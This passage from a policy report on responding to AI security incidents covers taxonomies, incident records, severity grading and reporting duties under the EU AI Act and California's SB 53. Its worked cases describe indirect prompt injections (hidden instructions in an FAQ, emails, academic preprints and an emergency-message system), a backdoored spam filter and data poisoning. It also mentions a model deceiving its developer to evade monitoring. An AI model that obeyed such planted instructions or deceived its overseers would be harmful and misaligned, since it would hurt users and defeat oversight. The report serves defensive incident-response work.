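J-AISI's book mentions prompt injection and data poisoning, but it doesn't list the institute's own catalogue of attacks among its four references or use the catalogue's classes or impacts. It leaves implementation guides and procedures to later publications. It calls for a common protocol that would specify what to stop and isolate in an incident and how to recover. In May 2026, Nimura noted that the book doesn't specifically describe how to assess whether an organisation, as opposed to a system, is ready for an incident.

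Other guidance doesn't start from the attack class either.

| Guidance | What the response mainly depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | General incident type and risk | Move an infected computer to an isolated network |
| Brennen | The individual AI system | Follow the containment plan written before deployment |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework | Suspend the autonomy of a compromised AI system |
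| Japan AI Safety Institute | The affected component | Disconnect one outside service |

The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST was still developing the profile in January 2026, when the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published its book. According to J-AISI, staff following the profile should analyse evidence specific to AI, such as model logs. NIST was also developing more detailed security controls for AI systems.

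In-Q-Tel's guidebook, which Brennen summarises, is closer to a plan that staff could follow. Besides a containment plan for each system, Brennen lists nine topics for an AI incident response policy, including who makes decisions, how to triage incidents, how to preserve affected systems and data, and when to watch an attacker instead of stopping the attack. But the organisation has to write the policy itself, so the list's value depends on how well it does so. The 2025 AI playbook from CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, by contrast, is mainly about sharing information on AI incidents.

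Starting from the system lets staff respond before they settle on a label. In another of J-AISI's scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and the support chatbot begins telling customers that all returns are free. J-AISI's book calls this an indirect prompt injection. Someone using the institute's catalogue might prefer "knowledge poisoning", because a planted document is making the chatbot give wrong answers. Either way, staff should switch to a backup copy of the list.

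A plan for each system can get the response started. The attack class becomes more important after that first step, when it can guide the investigation. If the planted text is an instruction, staff should check what else the chatbot did while following it. If it is just a false statement, they mainly need to correct the answers that customers received.

### What organisations report doing

Ideally, the choice of action would rest on evidence about what has worked. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's incident monitor, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort them into 32 types, with up to five types per entry. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, and the researchers classified nearly all the rest.

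Investigation was the most common response, appearing in about a third of the 6,893 classified entries. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 34% to 45% of entries, depending on the collection. Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in 20% to 25%, and denial or avoidance in 3% to 4%.

It would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of organisations failed to contain their incidents, because some containment is classified under a separate type, "Incident Response & Recovery", and news articles seldom mention internal repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that some of the reported actions were only announcements. The same incident can also appear in more than one collection.

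The large numbers make the classification look more precise than it is. One entry, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, received a label for restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool. When two people independently labelled 300 entries, they chose identical sets of labels for only 81 (27%), although they often agreed on some labels. Like the model, they had the names of the types but no definitions. A government that publishes a list of responses should therefore define each one, or organisations will report the same action under different names.

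The individual cases are more useful for understanding the link between class and action. Popchanovska and colleagues describe at least 17 academic preprints, from 14 institutions, that contained hidden prompts telling AI tools to write positive reviews. This is the same kind of attack as the one on the planning agent, but here there was no warehouse to stop or permissions to revoke. The reported responses were the planned withdrawal of one preprint from a conference and a promise by the South Korean university KAIST to write guidelines on the use of AI. The people who had to respond were conference organisers and university managers, who would have had little use for a technical playbook on prompt injection.

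Sometimes an outside authority decides that a system must be contained. In 2023, after a data breach at OpenAI, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary limit on the processing of Italian users' data. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after fixing several of the violations the authority had identified. Containing the system by country matched the regulator's powers, though it makes no sense as a technical boundary. A company that serves several countries should therefore be able to switch off its system in just one of them.

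Popchanovska and colleagues did not test whether any of these responses worked. They propose linking responses to outcomes such as recovery time and whether similar incidents recurred. Until someone does this, advice about which action suits which attack will rest mostly on reasoning about how the attacks work and on the experience of individual teams.

### Should the taxonomy contain the actions?

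One option is to include response actions in the taxonomy, so that incident responders can consult one document instead of two. Writing an action for each class would also help the designer quickly notice any class that needs two different responses, such as a single class covering both direct and indirect prompt injection.

One reason to keep playbooks separate is NIST's experience with its incident guide. The previous edition stayed in force from 2012 to 2025, while incidents became more frequent and recovery time grew in many cases from a day or two to weeks or months. For the 2025 edition, Nelson and colleagues removed the detailed instructions and moved most of the links to a website, which NIST can update without issuing a new edition. An AI taxonomy with detailed instructions would probably become outdated even faster.

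A government author also can't know what a particular company's system can do. An instruction to suspend the user's account, for example, would have done nothing about the shipment. Staff might still follow it first because it came from an official source.

Separate playbooks can also go out of date. When J-AISI made knowledge poisoning a class of its own, a company may have had the right instructions filed under prompt injection, so staff who looked up the new class would have found nothing. Each playbook therefore needs to name the edition of the taxonomy it uses, and someone has to check it whenever a new edition appears.

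The best solution is probably to divide the material by how quickly it changes. The way an attack works changes slowly, so a taxonomy can safely include what follows directly from it. Tools, permissions and contacts change all the time and belong in a playbook. For knowledge poisoning, the division might look like this:

| In the taxonomy | In the company's playbook |
|---|---|
| Check the document store | Where the store is and who can edit it |
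| Save the suspect document and its editing history first | How to export them |
| Isolate the document or its source | How to remove it from search without stopping the assistant |
| Replacing the model won't help | Which backup of the store to use and who approves the change |

J-AISI could write the left-hand column for all twelve of its attack types in a few pages. Companies would have to fill in the right-hand column for each of their systems, which is far more work. They should start with agents that can send messages, spend money or move goods, because these can do damage before anyone has read their output.

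## Recording incidents, grading severity and meeting reporting duties

After the first response, staff have to record the incident, decide how serious it was and find out whether they must report it to an authority. The record should include the attack class, but staff can't work out the severity or the reporting deadline from that class.

### Separate records for the weakness and the event

Bieringer and colleagues propose vulnerability records, which describe a weakness in an AI system and the attack it allows, and incident records, which describe an event and the harm it caused. Each record can link to several of the other kind, because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

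The backdoored spam filter shows why separate records are useful. Suppose the email provider skips its malware scan for any message the filter approves. This is a second vulnerability, and combined with the backdoor it lets malware reach the provider's customers. A school that downloaded the same model scans all its mail, so it receives scam emails but no malware, and its incident involves only the backdoor. If each organisation filled in a single combined form, they might describe the backdoor under different names. With separate records, the school can link to the provider's description, and anyone can count the incidents the backdoor has caused.

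The vulnerability record has 17 fields and the incident record has 18.

| Part | Vulnerability record | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details | ID, reporter, organisation, date, linked incidents | ID, reporter, organisation, date, linked vulnerabilities |
| Description | Model type, version and specification; intended use; origin of the data, weights and code; hardware; system prompt; attack; whether the attack targeted only the model | Whether the event was physical; life-cycle stage; actual use; who had access to what; security measures; fail-safe measures; attacker's intent |
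| Consequences | None | Rules violated; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability; whether other systems could be affected |
| Appendix | Comments | Links to other incidents; comments |

The attack class is one of these 35 fields. Bieringer and colleagues used an existing list of attacks in their trials but allow any framework, so a company could enter a NIST identifier or a J-AISI letter. They put the attack in the vulnerability record and the harm in the incident record. This makes sense because the backdoor works the same way at the school and the email provider but does different damage.

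The fields are based on interviews with twelve experts in 2024 and on existing databases and research. Early reviewers complained that the scheme was bureaucratic and included fields that reporters might be unable or unwilling to fill in. Bieringer and colleagues reply that organisations can use a subset, but have not settled which fields should be mandatory. If every company chooses its own subset, the records will be hard to compare. The scheme also doesn't yet cover AI agents or systems with several models, although an extension for agents is in progress.

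### Warning others who use the same parts

Several fields could help someone find other organisations at risk.

| Field | Who might need a warning |
|---|---|
| Model version | Anyone running the same version |
| Origin of the weights | Anyone who downloaded or fine-tuned the same base model |
| Origin of the data | Anyone who trained a model on the same dataset |
| Origin of the code | Anyone using the same version of a library |
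| Whether other systems could be affected | Organisations that the reporter believes are exposed |

For the backdoored filter, the origin of the weights matters most. The school may have fine-tuned and renamed the model, so a search for the provider's model version would miss it. For poisoned data, the dataset matters more, because two unrelated models could have learned from the same false examples. The label "data poisoning" would not help either victim find the other.

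But these fields mostly identify suppliers. The email provider knows which repository it used but not who else downloaded the model. The repository's operator may know, so the provider has to warn the operator before anyone can warn the others who downloaded it. The scheme has no field for recording whether anyone has passed the warning on. Adding one, with a date, would make it easier to notice when nobody has.

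Publishing everything at once could also help attackers. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, shares several contributors with the scheme and explains how security teams usually handle this problem. Teams can publicise a weakness widely if attackers already know about it, but if few people know, it may be better to keep it secret until users can fix it. Separate records help here too, because the provider could send the vulnerability record to other users of the model while keeping the incident record, which includes its customers' losses, to itself.

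### The status of the ETSI standard

Bieringer and colleagues write that ETSI, a European standards body, selected their scheme in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. The part of the standard where the scheme would fit best doesn't seem to be out yet.

In March 2026, ETSI published two technical specifications, Parts 1 and 2 of *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting*. Part 1 describes a shared directory for finding incident collections, standards and related information. Part 2 sets out a general incident record. Both refer to a third part, the "Security Container". In June 2026, the page of the responsible committee, ETSI's *TC SAI*, listed the first two parts but not the third.

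Part 2 builds on the OECD's reporting framework and has 30 fields, eight of them mandatory, including the type of harm and the severity. Reporters can also say whether the incident is linked to the training data, the model or several AI systems. But Part 2 has no dedicated field for the attack technique or the vulnerability, so a company would have to put "indirect prompt injection" in the free text. *When it comes to AI incidents* had warned that the OECD framework lacked the details security teams need, and suggested either leaving security incidents out or adding an extension for them. ETSI's planned third part follows the second suggestion.

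ISO and IEC have a working draft of another standard based on the same OECD framework, according to the NIST presentation *ISO/IEC 25870*. A company that needs a format now could use ETSI's Part 2 for the general facts and attach a vulnerability record from the Bieringer scheme. It would probably have to convert those records later.

### The same attack, three severities

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email that an AI assistant will read. The attack is an indirect prompt injection whatever the instruction is, but the damage depends on what the assistant does.

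| What the assistant does | Functional impact | Information impact | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a joke to its summary | None | None | Regular |
| Forwards a customer's medical letters | None | Privacy breach | Not recoverable |
| Deletes every customer's mail | High | Integrity loss | Supplemented |

The grades come from the 2012 edition of NIST's incident guide. Functional impact is how far the organisation can still provide its services. Information impact is whether someone has seen, taken, changed or deleted sensitive information. Recoverability is how much time and help the organisation needs to recover. "Regular" means its existing staff can do the work in a predictable time, and "supplemented" means they need extra resources. The second case is "not recoverable" because nobody can retrieve a medical letter once a stranger has read it.

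Most of the difference between the rows comes from the assistant's permissions, so a company could estimate the worst likely severity of a prompt injection in advance by listing what each assistant can read, change and send. Each estimate would apply to that assistant rather than to prompt injection as a class.

Keeping the three grades separate also helps staff decide what to do first, because a single score from one to five wouldn't show which incidents they can fix quickly. If they can end an outage in ten minutes, they should probably do that before investigating a leak they can't reverse, even if the leak is worse.

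### How US agencies gave up numbered categories

US federal agencies once reported incidents to US-CERT, a response team whose work CISA has since taken over. They used numbered categories, such as unauthorised access (category 1), denial of service (2), malicious code (3) and improper use (4). The deadline depended largely on the category. Agencies had an hour to report unauthorised access, but generally a day for malicious code and a week for improper use. A virus that slowed one receptionist's computer went into the same category as one that destroyed a research database.

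US-CERT dropped these categories in guidelines that took effect in October 2014. Agencies then had one hour to report any incident the guidelines covered, and they described it by functional impact, information impact and recoverability. They could still report how the attacker got in, but in a separate field.

This history is a good argument against attaching a severity or a deadline to each class in an AI taxonomy. US-CERT still wanted to know the method of attack, though, so the history doesn't show that the classes were useless. One drawback of the new system is that staff often can't judge the impact within an hour, so their first grades are estimates that somebody has to update.

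An AI incident record needs a fourth grade for harm to people, property or the environment, because the three attributes measure damage to an organisation's services and information. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice and the patient died, the incident could still score "none", "none" and "regular" if the chatbot stayed online, leaked no information and needed only a small repair.

ETSI's Part 2 requires reports to state the type of harm, which helps, but its severity scale is weak. The suggested values are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident", with "incident" printed twice. "Disaster" is missing, although Part 1 defines it. A reporter can enter another value, but "incident" could still cover both a wrong parking fine and a month of lost business.

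### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Legislators grade incidents mainly by harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. ETSI reproduces the text, which sets these limits:

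| Harm | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a term for certain breaches that affect people in several countries. The count starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the serious incident. Within these limits, the provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

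A provider could therefore have to report data poisoning within two, ten or 15 days, or not at all. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition leaves out near misses, so a provider that finds a dangerous backdoor before anyone triggers it does not have to report it under Article 73.

Article 73 also affects containment. Before informing the authority, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Overwriting the only copy of a poisoned model by retraining it could therefore create a legal problem as well as a technical one. Deployers that identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

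The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template for providers, has separate fields for the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it was reportable. The Bieringer scheme has only the date of the incident, so a company could not calculate the reporting deadline from that record alone. Companies that use the scheme should add the other two dates.

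### Draft guidance on causes and harm

The European Commission published the template for reporting serious AI incidents with draft guidance on Article 73. According to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the consultation on the draft ran until 7 November 2025. The Act required final guidance by August 2025. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still describes the guidance as a draft on a page that gives the new 2027 and 2028 dates.

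According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft's examples of serious harm to health include life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. Harm can therefore be serious even if the person recovers.

The draft's position on causes is harder to apply to attacks. DLA Piper reports that, under the draft, causation should cover only systems used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, and should exclude incidents that result from incorrect or unexpected use. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document, the employee who opens it is using the system as intended, but the attacker is not. A provider might argue that the attack was unexpected use. That argument would be weak for prompt injection, which is well known, but might be stronger for a new technique. The final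 guidance should settle whether such attacks count, because otherwise companies could treat the same attack differently.

### When the EU duties apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The rules now start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the regulation's recitals that technical standards and national authorities were late.

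It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents moved too. Latvijas Banka says it did and gives the same two dates. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, says Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products.

The disagreement comes from the structure of the Act. The Omnibus postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it wasn't postponed. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to say which systems Article 73 covers. Latvijas Banka's reading therefore seems more workable, but a company whose product injures someone before 2028 shouldn't rely on it without legal advice. Other product safety rules may require a report anyway.

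Even after those dates, many older systems will be exempt. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Council of the European Union says new units of an older model are also exempt if the design is unchanged. The same attack could therefore hit two hiring tools in 2029, and only the newer tool's provider would have to report it.

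A separate rule covers the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for these models.

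The AI Office also has a larger role in supervising systems built on such models, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists as one of eight main changes. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises the system instead of a national authority. A company should therefore find out in advance which authority would receive its reports.

### Critical safety incidents in California

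California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which are the models trained with the most computing power. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers have to report:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
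- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act had much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

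The first kind of incident comes closest to an attack class, but labeling the attack isn't enough to establish that it meets the definition. If a spy copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft doesn't qualify, however valuable the model was. The fourth kind requires no harm, so California covers some events that Article 73 leaves out. It also requires staff to judge whether a model was being deceptive. Neither the NIST taxonomy nor the J-AISI catalogue would help with that, because both cover attacks on models.

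### An attack on an emergency line

A hypothetical case shows how class, severity and deadline can change at different times. In January 2028, a company starts selling an AI system that ranks written emergency messages by urgency. The Act lists this use as high-risk, and the system is new, so Article 73 applies. A city's dispatch centre buys the system, which keeps earlier messages in memory so that it can recognise when several messages report the same accident.

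On the evening of 3 March, someone sends a message containing an instruction to rank everything from one district as routine. An hour later, a dispatcher notices that urgent messages are at the bottom of the list, and the centre goes back to sorting by hand. By then, an ambulance has arrived 40 minutes late for a man with a heart attack.

| Date | What staff know | Attack class | Latest report under Article 73 |
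|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The rankings are wrong | Unknown | No known serious incident yet |
| 4 March | A message contained an instruction; the man is in a critical condition because of the delay | Indirect prompt injection | 19 March |
| 9 March | The man has died | Indirect prompt injection | 14 March |

The class stays the same after 4 March, but on a cautious reading the man's death brings the deadline forward five days, from 19 March to 14 March. That reading counts ten days from when the centre became aware of the serious incident. If the count starts with the death, the deadline remains 19 March. The company shouldn't wait to settle which reading is right, because it must report as soon as a causal link seems reasonably likely, and it can send an incomplete report.

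Suppose the centre doesn't tell the company until 6 March. The company may already have lost two days, because the reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If an authority decided that the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the report would be due that same day. Such a decision seems unlikely, because the centre restored the service within an hour. The company still has good reason to require its customers, by contract, to call on the day they discover a problem.

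The 2012 attributes make the incident look moderate. The functional impact was medium, because one district lost a critical service for an hour. The information impact was arguably an integrity loss, because the attacker changed the rankings. Recovery was regular, because staff only had to clear the system's memory and restart it. Without a separate grade for harm to people, the record would not show that someone had died.

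Other laws could add deadlines. If the attacker had also obtained callers' messages, EU data protection law would generally give the dispatch centre 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, even if the system ran on a frontier model, because the incident caused one death and the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The model's developer would still want a lawyer to check whether following a stranger's instruction counts as a loss of control.

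Once staff have saved the evidence, the company can open a vulnerability record for the way the system treats messages as instructions, and link the dispatch centre's incident to it. If other cities use the same version, the company should warn them on 4 March, long before the report is due, because the same message would probably work on their systems too.

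## Testing whether a taxonomy works

An invented case like the dispatch centre's, where staff found the right class for their attack within a day, can make any taxonomy look easy to use. A real test has to check whether every case fits a class (coverage), whether different people choose the same class for the same case (agreement), and whether the label improves the response (usefulness). These checks match three of the six classic tests (exhaustive, repeatable and useful).

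A taxonomy can have full coverage and good agreement and still tell responders almost nothing, so each test needs its own evidence.

### Coverage: does every case fit?

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts AI risks into nine domains, which are divided into 53 "sub-threats". The domains are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain, and intellectual property theft. Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between May and November 2025, and all of them fitted.

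The cases weren't entirely new to the taxonomy, because Huwyler had used the same database to help decide which sub-threats to prioritise. For a random sample of new cases, the result would be strong. If 2.3% of all incidents fitted no class, a sample of 133 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.977¹³³ ≈ 0.95).

The domains are also very broad. Misuse alone accounted for 81 incidents (61%), and unreliable outputs for another 36 (27%). For a misuse incident, a responder might have to clean a document store after a prompt injection, ask a website to remove a deepfake video, or talk to a colleague about using an unapproved AI tool. The sub-threats would separate these cases, but Huwyler gives totals only for the domains.

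A taxonomy can also cover every case but have classes that overlap. The email provider's backdoored spam filter could go under "Model Backdooring" or "Tainted Open-Source Models" in the poisoning domain, or under "Compromised Pre-trained Model" in the supply chain domain.

A much larger study shows how a classifier can produce full coverage by assigning every case to a category, including cases that don't fit. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared OWASP's list of language-model risks with 6,639 incidents. Their basic classifier put every incident into one of 20 categories. When a human reviewer checked 1,200 incidents, about 38% belonged in none of them, often because they involved other kinds of AI, such as a biased hiring tool. True coverage for that sample was therefore about 62%, compared with 100% according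 to the classifier's output.

The low figure may reflect the scope of OWASP's list, which doesn't try to cover hiring tools, rather than a fault in it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same issue with a taxonomy of technical failures, which has no natural place for a deepfake made with a system that worked as designed. Testers therefore need a written scope before they test coverage, so they can distinguish a gap in the classes from a case the designer meant to exclude.

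A fairer test would freeze the classes, collect cases that were not used to design them, and let the coders answer "none". Popchanovska and colleagues did part of this for their taxonomy of responses to incidents. They held back 50 articles while designing it and found that the finished categories could describe the responses in all of them. They acknowledge that this is only supportive evidence, since they chose the articles by keyword and several of the incidents also appeared in the data used to build the taxonomy.

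### Measuring agreement

Researchers often measure agreement with the Jaccard index or Cohen's kappa. The Jaccard index suits cases that can have several labels. It is the number of labels two people share, divided by the number of different labels they used between them:

J = shared labels / all different labels

Suppose two analysts record the impacts of six incidents.

| Incident | Analyst A | Analyst B | Jaccard index |
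|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leak | Leak | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | Leak, bypass | Leak | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 3 | Leak, malfunction | Malfunction | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 4 | Malfunction | Malfunction | 1/1 = 1 |
| 5 | Malfunction | Malfunction, bypass | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 6 | Bypass | Leak | 0/2 = 0 |

The mean is 3.5/6, or about 0.58. This doesn't allow for the fact that people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa does:

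κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The analysts agree on whether incidents 1, 2, 4 and 5 involved a leak, so Pₒ is 4/6, or 0.67. Each analyst says "leak" for half of the incidents. If they were guessing at that rate, both would say yes 25% of the time and both would say no 25% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.5. Kappa for this question is (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.33, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 67% figure suggests.

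The correction for chance agreement matters most when one class dominates. Two people who assigned Huwyler's nine domains at random, in the proportions Huwyler found, would agree on about 45% of incidents. If two real analysts agreed on 80%, their kappa would be only (0.80 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.64.

Some disagreements, such as confusing direct with indirect prompt injection, can change the incident response, but neither measure shows which ones do. A test should therefore report which classes people confused as well as an overall score.

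### What small agreement tests can support

Bieringer and colleagues tested their reporting scheme on five incidents from existing databases, which three of them coded. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the incidents, with a mean of 0.71. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems.

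These results are encouraging for a form with many open questions, but five incidents is a very small sample. A type of attack that accounts for 10% of incidents has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in it. The coders had also helped write the scheme, so people who knew only the published definitions would probably agree less.

Perfect scores need the same caution. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an outside engineer independently classified 20 failures of AI systems and agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. The engineer had seen only the class definitions and the incident descriptions, which is good practice. But if they agreed on just 86% of cases in general, they would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. An agreement rate of 86% would put kappa at about 0.82, which is high but leaves room for regular mistakes.

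Researchers can also raise a score by adjusting their method to the test cases. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model identified the work tasks involved in 100 incidents. Its kappa against the researchers' labels was 0.76, below the 0.89 between the researchers themselves. After they studied its errors and rewrote the prompt, kappa on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.97. Some of that improvement is probably real, but measuring how much would require testing the new prompt on different incidents.

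### Can language models do the classifying?

Bieringer and colleagues also tried ChatGPT, whose Jaccard index against the human coders was only about 0.55. They concluded that language models should support human coders but not replace them.

A later test by Popchanovska and colleagues gave a better result. They compared GPT-5-mini's labels for 300 records with those of two people who hadn't seen the model's labels. The model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. The Jaccard index was 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each person, compared with 0.66 between the two people. Kappa was 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.76.

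The rise from 0.55 to about 0.8 can't be attributed to better models alone, because the tasks differed. ChatGPT had to fill in an open-ended form about security incidents, whereas GPT-5-mini chose from 32 fixed labels for responses. The people in the second test also worked from summaries that GPT-5-mini had extracted, so they couldn't catch anything it had missed in the articles. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 87% faithful to their sources.

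Some classes are also weaker than the average suggests. For "Conflict of Interest Protections", kappa between the two people was just 0.17. Lambros and Wilson found an even wider spread with security categories. Their classifier was right about 93% of the time when it chose prompt injection, but 13% of the time when it chose "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", largely because it confused these with data and model poisoning. It also had difficulty separating the exposure of hidden instructions from prompt injection, since attackers often use prompt injection to expose those instructions.

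People struggle with some of these boundaries too. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of AI or as an attack through images, and Lambros and Wilson write that their reviewer found such cases hard to resolve. He first labelled the incidents without seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with their consensus on about 75% of them. After seeing the votes, he overruled the consensus on only 46%. Seeing the votes may have led him to correct mistakes or to abandon correct answers, and it is impossible to tell which from a single reviewer's labels.

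None of these tests used the NIST or J-AISI classes, and the coders generally worked from finished accounts, while responders have much less information. In a better test for responders, coders would label each incident using only the first day's evidence, then label it again using all the evidence. If agreement were poor in the first round and good in the second, the definitions would be fine, but staff would need a broader class to start with.

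### How the AI Incident Database handles disagreement

The AI Incident Database has allowed for some disagreement from the start. Organisations can add their own taxonomies, each with separate tags, so nobody has to agree on a single scheme (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). The reason is that "reasonable parties" may have good grounds for classifying an incident differently (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*).

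The database now hosts a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a taxonomy of technical failures called Goals, Methods, and Failures, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's classes.

Even when a database hosts several taxonomies, annotators can disagree about how to apply each one. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators classified every incident independently, others reviewed their work, and some records went through a further random check. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but didn't eliminate them, partly because people's cultural and personal experience affects how they judge harm. For the failure taxonomy, annotators also record their reasoning and the passage they relied on, so someone who disagrees can see whether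 the annotator used different evidence or understood the class differently.

This care takes a lot of work. In 2021, CSET had classified every incident in the database. By 2024, its newer harm taxonomy covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, and the failure taxonomy covered 188. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model assigns the MIT classes, so classification can keep up with new incidents. But other automated tests did poorly on some classes, which is a reason for people to check a sample from every class.

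### Usefulness: does the label improve the response?

No published trial seems to have compared response times or errors with and without an AI threat taxonomy. Bieringer and colleagues leave usability studies of their scheme to future work.

The closest evidence comes from a Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which sorted 156 serious failures of a service that runs AI models into four classes: infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. When engineers relabelled 31 of the incidents, kappa was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. This consistency may come partly from a rule that engineers should classify an incident with several causes by the one mentioned first in its summary. That cause isn't always the one that responders need to fix.

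Ranganathan and colleagues say that the taxonomy guided repairs that reduced the impact of incidents and sped up recovery. For example, after engineers changed how the service handled long requests, one customer's timeout error rate fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month. This suggests the repair worked, but there was no comparison group, and experienced engineers might have made the same repair without the taxonomy. Recovery times also didn't improve steadily. Engineers resolved three quarters of incidents within about 32 hours in April 2025, but took about 49 hours to do so in May.

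In 75 of the study's 156 incidents, the engineers took no action beyond monitoring, so a better label could at most have saved them some time on diagnosis.

### A trial that could be run

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) ran a similar experiment with pairs of students in a simulated security operations centre, where staff watch a network for attacks. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of two configurations, gave everyone a short training session, and injected attacks into the network traffic during a 50-minute exercise. A trial of taxonomies could keep this design but vary the documents instead of the configuration.

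Every team would receive the same logs, system diagram and general incident guide. Half the teams would also get an AI threat taxonomy, and the others would get background reading of the same length, so that the groups differed only in the content of their extra reading. Teams shouldn't switch groups halfway, because those that started with the taxonomy would still remember it.

Each team would handle four incidents at the email provider:

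- a spammer poisons the training data;
- someone plants a false document in the assistant's document store;
- an email contains hidden instructions for the assistant;
- an engineer ships a faulty update.

The last scenario has no attacker, so it would show whether an attack taxonomy leads people to see attacks where there are none. Someone other than the taxonomy's authors should write the scenarios, because the authors might choose cases that suit their classes.

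The trial would mainly measure how long a team takes to carry out a containment step that works, with a limit of 50 minutes per incident. Graders who don't know which documents a team had would also count harmful errors, such as wiping evidence or suspending a victim's account. They would need a list of acceptable actions agreed before the trial.

Suppose teams take 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and a saving of eight minutes would be worth having. For an 80% chance of detecting that saving at the usual 5% significance level, with one incident per team, each group needs

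n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 8² ≈ 35.3,

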